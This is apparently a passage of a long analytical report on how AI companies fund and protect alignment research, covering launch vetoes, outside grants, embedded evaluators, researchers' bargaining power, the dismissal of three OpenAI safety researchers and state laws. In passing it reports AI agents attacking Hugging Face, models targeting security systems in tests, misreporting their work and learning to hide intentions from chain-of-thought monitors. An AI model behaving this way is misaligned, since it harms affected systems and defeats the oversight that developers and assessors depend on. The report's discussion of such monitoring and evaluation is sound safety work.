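The system takes up staff time as well as chips. A top-priority alert pages the safety, security and research teams, who have half an hour to decide whether it is a false alarm. An alignment researcher on call may lose much more time than that if the alert interrupts difficult work.

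Monitoring can still be a good use of compute. OpenAI's monitors for models' reasoning did not run on the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack, and the company took days to notice. In September it had an alert within minutes. Monitoring should be counted as a cost of developing and running a model, like electricity. OpenAI has said that it won't pass the cost on to customers, so the money must come from elsewhere in the company, though nobody has reported that it came from alignment research. A company could protect that research by charging each model's monitoring to the team that trains or sells the model.

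### How a veto can help research

A veto can also make alignment research more attractive to product managers. A model that misreports its work may cause some complaints if nobody can stop its launch, but the same fault can lead to large losses in sales if a committee will hold the model back. If a new model would raise OpenAI's revenue of about $10 billion a quarter by 5 percent, each month of delay would cost about $170 million in sales. An alignment team that could fix the fault a month sooner would be worth far more to the company than the team's salaries.

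GPT-6.1 Astra gives some support to the idea that the power to stop a release can encourage companies to fund alignment research. According to Mint, OpenAI had made the model less likely to give up on difficult tasks, but had to balance this persistence against the risk of unsafe or unauthorised actions. A researcher who had found a way to make the model persistent without increasing that risk might have allowed an October launch to go ahead, so product managers now have a good reason to pay for that work.

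OpenAI also credits slow research for the good behaviour of the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which it called the culmination of "several long-running alignment workstreams". These included changes to the initial training and more careful grading during reinforcement learning. In an OpenAI test based on the Hugging Face attack, a model could target the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56 percent of cases without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

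However, the test was OpenAI's own. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a different set of simulations. If OpenAI is right about Astra, years of alignment research helped the company release a valuable model. If its test missed something important, the veto only rewarded passing the test, and a shallower fix that also passed would have satisfied a product manager just as well.

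A launch veto will mainly encourage research on faults that testers can already measure. It will do less to encourage research on how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, because no such system is waiting for approval. To create demand for that research, a company would have to announce its release conditions several model generations in advance.

OpenAI's November essay makes a similar proposal, in which companies would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before their models passed each of a series of capability thresholds. The criteria for the first threshold would focus on whether people could still monitor the models. OpenAI says monitoring gets harder as models become more capable, and its 2025 research found that penalising a model in training for bad intentions in its reasoning can teach it to hide them. A company that expected to reach the threshold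 in two years, and knew its current methods would fail there, would have a strong reason to start looking for better ones now.

InfoCom reports that the proposal leaves open who would enforce the thresholds. OpenAI would base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses some improvements in reasoning. Outsiders cannot check the figures OpenAI has published. A company could therefore dispute that it had reached a threshold just as the threshold began to apply.

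In September Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). If he is right, unsolved research problems should soon delay many more launches, and executives will have to choose between funding the research and lowering the standard for release. Product managers who expect the standard to be lowered will find it easier to lobby for that than to wait for the research.

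Andrew Freedman, of the AI safety group Fathom, expected market pressure and the difficulty of verifying alignment to determine how long OpenAI's caution lasted. Helen Toner, who welcomed the August pause, thought a company should take as long as it needed to meet a safety standard instead of setting a fixed delay. Her approach would do more for alignment research because a product team couldn't launch until somebody had solved the problem, whereas it could wait out a two-week pause.

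## Outside money and outside researchers

A launch veto may give product managers a reason to want alignment research, but the company still pays for that research and chooses who does it. Outsiders have tried to weaken this control by giving AI companies money for safety and placing their own researchers inside them. The companies also pay for alignment research at universities and institutes, where no product manager can interrupt it.

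### Grants to a company

In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, gave OpenAI $30 million over three years. OpenAI was then a nonprofit with no product to sell. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board and was to oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. Open Philanthropy said at the time that it expected the partnership to matter more than the money.

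The grant was for general support, so OpenAI could spend it on alignment, more capable models or rent. Open Philanthropy mainly got a director, Karnofsky, who could ask questions and vote. He stayed until 2021, after the payments had ended. It is hard to say what the $30 million changed. Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI during those years, but he might well have done so without the grant.

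A donor could hardly buy the same influence now, because OpenAI takes in $30 million in less than seven hours at its revenue rate for the third quarter of 2026.

A grant for particular researchers may protect their work little better than general support would. Suppose a foundation offers to pay four named alignment researchers at an AI company for five years. They would still be the company's employees, so the company would normally own their results and decide what they could publish. It would also control their chips and their access to unreleased models, and could move them to a product launch in the second month. The foundation could stop paying, but losing the grant would matter little to a company with billions in revenue. These problems probably explain why such grants are rare.

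Even if the researchers stayed where they were, the grant might not increase spending on alignment. Suppose the company spends $10 million a year on the team and the foundation adds $4 million. If the company then cuts its contribution to $6 million, the team still has $10 million, and the foundation has in effect paid for whatever the company did with the $4 million it saved. Economists call this crowding out. It can happen without bad faith, because at budget time a team with outside money looks best able to afford a cut.

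| Arrangement (millions of dollars a year) | Company pays | Foundation pays | Team receives | Gain from the grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No grant | 10 | 0 | 10 | – |
| Grant without conditions, and the company cuts its share by the full amount | 6 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Grant without conditions, and the company cuts its share by half that amount | 8 | 4 | 12 | 2 |
| Contract holds the company's share at 10 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 4 |
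| Contract holds the company's share at 10, but it would otherwise have risen to 15 | 10 | 4 | 14 | −1 |

A contract can prevent the cut by fixing the company's own contribution. But in a fast-growing company, a fixed sum soon becomes too low. If the company would have raised its spending to $15 million without the grant, a contract that requires only $10 million could leave the team worse off than if there had been no grant. The foundation could instead require a percentage of the company's research budget, though it would need to see the accounts and agree with the company in advance on what counts as alignment research. The contract would also need to cover compute, since the company could keep paying its share of the salaries while cutting the team's access to chips.

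### Company money for researchers elsewhere

In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million, with contributions from several philanthropists. The companies created it alongside the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, to support researchers at universities, institutes and start-ups. The Meridian Institute was to administer the fund with advice from independent experts, experienced grantmakers and experts from AI companies, according to OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023). The companies therefore had some influence over which projects got money.

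The fund's main purpose was to develop new evaluations and red-teaming methods for the most capable models. Companies need such methods for their own releases, so much of the money probably went to safety work that was tied to releases but done outside the companies.

The Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK government's AI Security Institute, is much closer to long-horizon research. By February 2026 it had more than £27 million and had awarded its first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business also support the fund, as do charities and public bodies from several countries.

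OpenAI says its money didn't influence which projects were selected and only allowed the fund to support more of those that experts had already vetted. The fund's advisory board includes people with ties to the companies, such as Zico Kolter of OpenAI's SSC and a research scientist at Google DeepMind. The other five members include Yoshua Bengio, a university researcher, and Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research. Because the government institute runs the fund, OpenAI would struggle to steer grants away from research it disliked. It could more easily decline to contribute again, unless a levy made contributions compulsory.

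Most grants are between £50,000 and £1 million. Recipients may also get computing power and advice from the institute's scientists, but neither announcement promises them access to unreleased models. The whole fund is worth about $36 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used, which would rent about 1,000 of Nvidia's newest chips for a year at April 2026 prices. So the Alignment Project couldn't replace a company's experiments on frontier models even if it spent all its money on chips.

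Outside funding can do more for theory. The fund supports work in fields such as computational complexity, game theory and cryptography, much of which needs little computing power and no access to a company's private models. A mathematician at a university can continue this work while a company deals with a "code red". Outside grants therefore protect some of the long-horizon work that is hardest to justify inside a company.

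The OpenAI Foundation could become a larger funder. It expected to invest at least $1 billion in the year from March 2026 across four programmes. One of these, AI resilience, covers biosecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on children. OpenAI said the model safety work would include independent testing, industry standards and foundational research. The announcement didn't divide the money among the programmes or their areas. If the Foundation split $1 billion equally among the four programmes, and then among the three areas of AI resilience, model safety would get about $83 million, more than twice the size of the Alignment Project.

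Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, leads the programme, and most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. They could still make excellent grants, but an applicant who wanted to study OpenAI's failures would have reason to worry about how they would judge the proposal. The Foundation's agreement with California gives it access to OpenAI's models, but the agreement is unclear about whether it can share that access. If it can, the researchers it funds could run experiments that now require a job at the company, an opportunity other funders can't offer.

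### Placing outsiders inside a company

Companies have let outsiders test their models for years. With GPT-4, OpenAI began supporting independent evaluations of early model versions before release, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. In an exercise in early 2026, several companies gave METR their most capable internal models and private information about how they used AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says the companies then approved which private information METR could disclose.

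On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving embedded assessors continuing, employee-like access, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei wanted the assessors to check whether companies followed their own safety practices and commitments, to report incidents, and to examine both the finished models and how companies train them.

An embedded assessor can avoid one of the problems with paying a company's own researchers. Anthropic can't reassign a METR evaluator to a product launch, even one who works in Anthropic's office, because METR is still the employer. But the company still controls the access the evaluator needs, and the two sides have to negotiate how much to allow.

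Publication was the hardest part of those negotiations. As late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, according to unnamed people cited in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. The companies feared that evaluators might carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

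The negotiators also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Applying the ban to whole organisations would have made qualified evaluators harder to find, because few groups have the necessary skills, and would have made it harder for evaluators to compare companies.

### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged information and the design of its models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR may publicly question them without revealing what was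 removed.

Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. But Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that other METR researchers can't see the team's work, even if they work with Anthropic on separate projects. This separation lets METR work with several companies without giving all its staff access to each company's secrets.

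Other evaluators get less freedom. Anthropic plans three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started in that tier by reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards. This might be a sensible way to build trust, but it also gives a new evaluator a reason to avoid offending the company during its first review.

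### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz quotes the terms at length and welcomes the choice of assessors, but argues that their access is nothing like an employee's.

| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; access limited to agreed claims, models and periods |
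| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed; a second assessment awaits agreement |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

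The assessors can see more than a customer or an ordinary academic. Apollo, for example, will get unreleased models, intermediate versions from training, and records of how training changed them. METR can choose its own priorities and experiments within the run it is studying. Finding out whether training encourages models to deceive their developers could help with future systems as well as the next release.

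Access to people is more restricted. Apollo can suggest employees to interview, but OpenAI selects them. If anyone else contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report. An alignment researcher whose team had lost half its chips therefore could not discuss the loss with Apollo in confidence unless OpenAI had already approved the contact. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where employees discuss their work.

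OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, said they were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, called the promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI also approves the members of some of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright violations, which OpenAI denies.

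Altman promised employee-like access, and these terms don't provide it. The assessments still have some value, because assessors with narrow access could find a serious fault in a training run. But they would be much less likely to find a problem that OpenAI had not asked them to look for.

### Disputes and publication

OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would reveal intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold data just because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. A similar rule applies to redactions in Apollo's reports. The permitted grounds for withholding could still cover a lot of embarrassing material, since the details of a training run may be both a trade secret and the best evidence of a fault.

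Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report that and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets out a process for resolving disputes. But if an assessor wants more evidence than the company will release, its main remedy is to tell readers that evidence is missing.

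This is an improvement on an earlier trial, in which METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. OpenAI staff accompanied both researchers, who could use only company devices that stayed on the premises. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary, and the researchers couldn't independently disclose what was redacted. OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities they found in its production safeguards, but the researchers haven't verified the fixes.

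An evaluator who expects to need a company's cooperation again may soften a report without being asked, even where the company has no veto. METR and Redwood also investigated the Hugging Face attack. They planned two days at OpenAI but needed six, spread over three visits, and got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually received. But as The Indian Express noted, they acknowledged that concern about deterring companies from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their report.

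### Who pays, and who can end the arrangement

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. This removes an obvious source of bias, though METR's team still depends on Anthropic for access. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work for OpenAI. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, but Goodfire sells interpretability tools and still has a commercial reason to keep an important customer.

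Job prospects can create a similar conflict. An assessor who hopes to join OpenAI afterwards may avoid criticising the people who would decide whether to hire them. OpenAI's protocols therefore include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods, which normally bar someone for a set time from moving between an evaluator and a company it has assessed, or from joining one of that company's rivals. Cooling-off periods are useful but can't remove every personal tie in a small field.

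Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic to be a real check on it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges' more important objection is that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. A bank can't dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic chose METR and could presumably end the arrangement.

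Embedded assessors can also crowd out a company's own work. If Goodfire's researchers take over debugging that OpenAI's interpretability team used to do, OpenAI could let that team focus on questions that take longer to answer, or it could shrink the team. None of the reported terms requires OpenAI to keep its safety staff at its current size.

The assessors could protect long-horizon research more directly by checking whether companies keep their promises about it. Mowshowitz points out that none of OpenAI's four agreements covers whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. So nobody outside OpenAI has the job of checking its 2023 pledge of computing power. METR can publish findings about Anthropic's practices, but Anthropic hasn't promised alignment research any particular share of its computing power, so METR could report a cut but couldn't call it a breach.

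## Researchers' own bargaining power

If Anthropic cuts its alignment research, METR can report the cut, but the researchers can quit. Few people can run alignment experiments on a frontier model, so a company that wants to keep them may have to offer time, chips and freedom to publish as well as money. This protection is informal, and a manager grants it because the company would otherwise lose somebody it needs.

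Suppose a team wants 1,000 chips for a year, which would cost about $24 million at February 2026 rental prices. Its manager thinks that losing the team would cost the company $60 million in delayed work and recruitment, and that refusing would carry a 50 percent chance of losing it. The expected loss from refusing is $30 million, so she agrees. By April the same chips cost $36 million, so she refuses, although her estimates haven't changed. At that price, the team could get the chips only by becoming harder to replace or more likely to leave.

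### The price of research freedom

Researchers often accept lower pay in return for more freedom. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern used a small sample of postdoctoral biologists to test whether employers that let scientists take part in open science, for example by publishing, could pay them less. Comparing salaries across scientists would be misleading, because the most able ones tend to get both higher pay and more freedom. Many of the biologists had received several job offers before accepting one, so Stern compared offers made to the same person.

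In a hypothetical case, one biologist can earn $80,000 in a job that allows publishing or $100,000 in one that doesn't. A more sought-after colleague can earn $120,000 with publishing or $150,000 without. Each would give up a fifth of the higher salary to publish. But if the first takes the job without publishing and the second takes the job with it, a salary survey would show the publishing scientist earning $20,000 more.

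Stern compared job offers made to the same person and found that jobs with more scientific freedom paid roughly a fifth to a quarter less. The result held when he left out academic jobs. The figure is an average for one field more than twenty years ago, and some scientists care much more about publishing than others.

The pay discount also buys much less in AI than it did in biology. If an AI researcher on $1 million a year accepts a 20 percent cut, the company saves $200,000, enough to rent five or six of Nvidia's newest chips for a year at April 2026 prices. A researcher can plausibly trade pay for permission to publish, unless the results would help rivals, but no ordinary pay cut will cover the cost of an experiment on a frontier model.

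Researchers who trade pay for research freedom also take a risk, because they accept less money from the first day and the employer can withdraw the freedom later. Jan Leike called OpenAI's 20 percent pledge an effective retention tool, although his team reportedly never received most of the chips. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, warned researchers in October 2026 that a company can fire them at any time and break its commitments about how it will use their research.

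### Exit agreements and the "right to warn"

A researcher who leaves can also tell the public why, which may worry a company more than the vacancy. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who left the governance staff that April, said he had given up his equity so that he could criticise the company in future.

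OpenAI withdrew the terms within days of the report. In July, five senators sent the company a letter, published by Senator Brian Schatz's office, asking whether it followed the strict non-retaliation policies it required of its suppliers. NDTV reported that OpenAI promised in its reply not to enforce non-disparagement agreements against current or former employees unless it had also agreed not to disparage them.

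OpenAI had disbanded the Superalignment team that same May, so staff pressure got results on the exit terms but not on compute. This is probably largely because letting former employees speak required no chips and delayed no product, while keeping the old terms would have made recruiting harder.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. They asked companies to allow criticism about risks, let employees raise concerns anonymously with boards, regulators and independent experts, and support a culture of open criticism. They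 also wanted protection for employees who disclosed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

The four current OpenAI employees who signed the letter did so anonymously. William Saunders, who had left the Superalignment team that February, signed by name and reprinted the letter in his Senate testimony in September. Saunders (2024) told the senators that he had "lost faith" in the companies to make responsible decisions about AGI on their own, and asked for independent oversight and mandatory transparency. The letter's demands covered protected speech but not research time or chips.

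### A letter that executives signed

Two years later, employees could sign an open letter alongside their own chief executive. "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. It had 1,134 signatories that day. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list, lists 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones.

The letter asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development, quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. It did not ask for a pause. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists Dario Amodei, four of his Anthropic co-founders, and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen as signatories. Mowshowitz's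 *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic soon endorsed the letter as companies.

Such broad support made the letter more persuasive in Washington, but it gave employees little leverage over their employers. The signatories demanded nothing from the companies and didn't threaten to stop work. They also disagreed about the remedy. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that he didn't know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

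Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, later guessed that the signatories, who by then numbered 1,386, made up 8 to 10 percent of all employees at frontier AI companies. By contrast, nearly all of OpenAI's staff joined the revolt that brought Sam Altman back in November 2023, with one clear demand. Staff can evidently force a company to change course, but they have never tried to do so on behalf of a research programme.

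The 2026 letter may still have made it easier for executives to talk about slowing down. By the end of July, Altman had said that the industry might have to pace AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But he also called the Hugging Face attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", so he might well have said so without the letter.

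### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon announced on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, so no alignment project lost a researcher. He told the Wall Street Journal that Anthropic's reputation for safety had led him to move there from OpenAI earlier that year. He found the company's efforts sincere, but concluded that no company could build AGI responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

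Coxon resigned after four months at Anthropic, where employees must stay for six months before they own any of their shares. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he therefore had nothing to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. Forgoing the money made him more credible. However, he said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, but expected pressure to race to lead companies to cut corners or "skip steps in the oversight process". His resignation is evidence of what one insider feared, but it doesn't show that Anthropic had taken resources from alignment research.

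Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. There is no public sign that Anthropic punished him for saying so, which suggests that he was free to speak, at least on that occasion.

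Coxon's post had more than 115 million views by the following evening, if the platform's count is right. The resignation also caught lawmakers' attention, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR report. Four days after the announcement, Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Altman agreed.

Coxon's resignation may not have caused this. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack had appeared days before he resigned, and AP notes that some critics thought the executives were trying to attract investors before their share sales. Nobody has reported that either company gave its alignment researchers more time or chips because he left.

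### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, Balesni tested models for misalignment, and Wang co-led work on safety cases. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their open letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, describes these roles and argues that close work with outside experts is itself a safety mechanism.

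Korbak and Balesni had earlier led a paper on chain-of-thought monitoring, in which researchers read the reasoning steps a model writes down. OpenAI's staff used such records to reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face. By the summer of 2026, people at several AI companies were discussing designs that could reason for longer while writing down less. Balesni helped draft a proposal that companies avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning, and discussed it with an OpenAI board member and a senior executive, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. A company that accepted the proposal might have to give up a more capable product to keep chain-of-thought monitoring working.

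On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting "confused". OpenAI began a leak investigation and asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Investigators found that some of them had exchanged disappearing Signal messages with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research. A week later, OpenAI called all three into separate meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them.

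The table compares the two accounts, drawing on Hindustan Times, KJZZ, The Indian Express (2026) and Financial Express.

| Subject | The researchers' account | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | They received no written explanation and believe the stated reasons were pretexts. | They broke clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and the breach of trust went beyond what their letter describes. |
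| Contact with outsiders | Talking to METR was Korbak's job. OpenAI authorised Balesni to speak to Greenblatt, and he removed company secrets from what he shared. | The mishandling of information went beyond work with an outside evaluation group. |
| Signal | Disappearing messages are basic security practice. | The company had not approved Signal, but its use was not the only reason. |
| An executive's email | OpenAI told Wang this was why it fired her. She had asked for her access to be removed, opened one message by mistake and reported it. | The company had no problem with the access itself. |
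| The suspected leak | They never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company. | Investigators suspected a leak through Greenblatt. The public statement does not accuse the three of being The Information's source. |
| Safety concerns | Korbak believes OpenAI fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its models. | OpenAI encourages such debate, has never fired anyone for raising concerns and agrees with the letter's recommendations. |

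Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information, and METR, which has since hired him, declined to comment on the dismissals. OpenAI has not published evidence for its accusation or explained the further breach of trust. Companies normally keep such matters private, but this means outsiders can't check the charge. The researchers can't prove a retaliatory motive either, and if the disappearing messages are gone, neither side can use them as evidence.

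The circumstances fit both accounts. Any company might investigate a leak about the design of its best model, and OpenAI had tolerated a lot of criticism until then. Korbak had posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and was glad to be allowed to say so. But OpenAI fired him over contact with outsiders after giving him a job that required such contact. The researchers may also have broken a rule, and OpenAI might have forgiven a less troublesome employee for doing the same. In late October Balesni said that part of him hoped for "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

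Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* recalls that in April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. The similarity makes suspicion of OpenAI understandable, but it isn't evidence of what happened in 2026.

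The dismissals could make other researchers more cautious, whatever OpenAI's motive was. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. Those colleagues have not confirmed this publicly, and such fear is hard to document because people who feel it avoid reporters.

The letter asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside assessors and to set clear rules for working with outside safety groups. The company appointed assessors in November, including METR and Apollo Research, which Balesni had helped to found. His fear that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to drop METR has not come true. The rules are now clearer, but they restrict how freely employees can talk to the assessors.

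### Who can afford to leave

A threat to resign protects research only as long as the researcher stays. By May 2024, Transformer had counted eight people known for their concern about AI safety who had recently left OpenAI. Of the ten people who had done the substantive work on OpenAI's December 2023 announcement of Superalignment grants, only three were still there. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970 that the members who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to leave, even though they would have been its most effective critics.

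When researchers leave a company, they can help the field even if they hurt the company's own programme. The people who left OpenAI to found Anthropic now have far more control over research budgets than they would probably have had as employees. But most alignment researchers cannot raise the money to start a frontier laboratory, as those founders did.

Fame gives a few researchers bargaining power, but not always enough. Noam Shazeer and Jerry Tworek were famous and still did not get the compute they wanted. The three researchers whom OpenAI fired were well known in their field, so newspapers covered their case, but they still lost their jobs. If a company fired a junior researcher for the same reasons, the public might never hear of it.

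Unvested shares make it more expensive for researchers to leave. If a researcher joins with $4 million in shares that vest evenly over four years and leaves after one, she gives up $3 million at the original share price, or $9 million if the price has tripled. Rapid growth therefore raises the cost of leaving just as product pressure is likely to be increasing. If the company goes public, leaving can eventually become easier for long-serving staff, because they can sell their vested shares and live on the proceeds while they look for other work.

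A manager who knows this will take a threat to resign less seriously. In the opening example, if the manager thinks the team's unvested shares cut its chance of leaving from 50 to 20 percent, the expected loss from refusing falls to $12 million, half the cost of the chips even at the February price.

### If AI does more of the research

"Pacing the Frontier" starts from the companies' belief that they may soon automate AI research. Automation could leave the remaining researchers with much less leverage. If AI systems could do half of the team's work, losing the team might cost $30 million instead of $60 million. At a 50 percent chance of departure, the expected loss from refusing the team the chips would be $15 million, so the manager would refuse. A company also doesn't have to offer an AI system shares or permission to publish. With fewer employees involved in each project, fewer people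 could warn outsiders about a problem.

Automation could also make some researchers more valuable. When AI systems run the experiments, people still have to choose the questions and decide whether to trust the answers. Their judgment matters especially in alignment, because a misaligned system might produce convincing but wrong research. Suppose two members of a ten-person team learn to direct AI systems so well that losing them would cost the company $200 million. Those two would have more leverage than the whole team had before, while the other eight might have none.

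More automation would also make research depend more on chips, because automated researchers run on them, and this would favour the executives who allocate compute. The most likely result, for a while, is that a few trusted people gain influence and most of their colleagues lose it. Even those few would lose their advantage if AI systems became reliable judges of alignment research. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence suggests that expert human judgement is still scarce.

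Researchers who want lasting protection have reason to get it in writing while companies still need them. Their bargaining power is greatest before they accept a job, when they may have competing offers and no unvested shares to lose. A contract could guarantee a set number of chip-hours and permission to publish, subject to a security review with a deadline. It could also make all of a researcher's shares vest at once if the company closed the project early, so that closing it would cost the company money and the researcher could afford to leave.

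## What the law requires, and what it could require

Alignment researchers can negotiate a guarantee of computing power only if their employer is willing, but legislators could require companies to provide one. By late 2026, three US states and the European Union had adopted rules for companies that develop the most capable models, and six companies had signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. None of these rules sets a minimum amount of money, staff or computing power for safety research. They mostly govern models that a company is about to release or already uses, though a few provisions could help researchers.

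### Three state laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies most heavily to "large frontier developers", companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each of them must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" covering ten subjects. These include thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, outside assessments and the risks of using models inside the company, but not long-horizon research.

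The law could still strengthen a company's voluntary research commitment, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. If a company's framework promised 5 percent of its compute to alignment research each quarter and the company provided only 3 percent, the attorney general could sue. But the company could remove the promise, as long as it published the new framework and its reasons for the change within 30 days. The fine would also be small for a company like OpenAI, which takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes.

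New York's RAISE Act borrows much of California's language on frameworks, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. The act also creates an oversight office that can demand additional reports "to facilitate safety and transparency". The office could perhaps use this power to ask for figures on safety compute without a new law, though companies might challenge such a demand.

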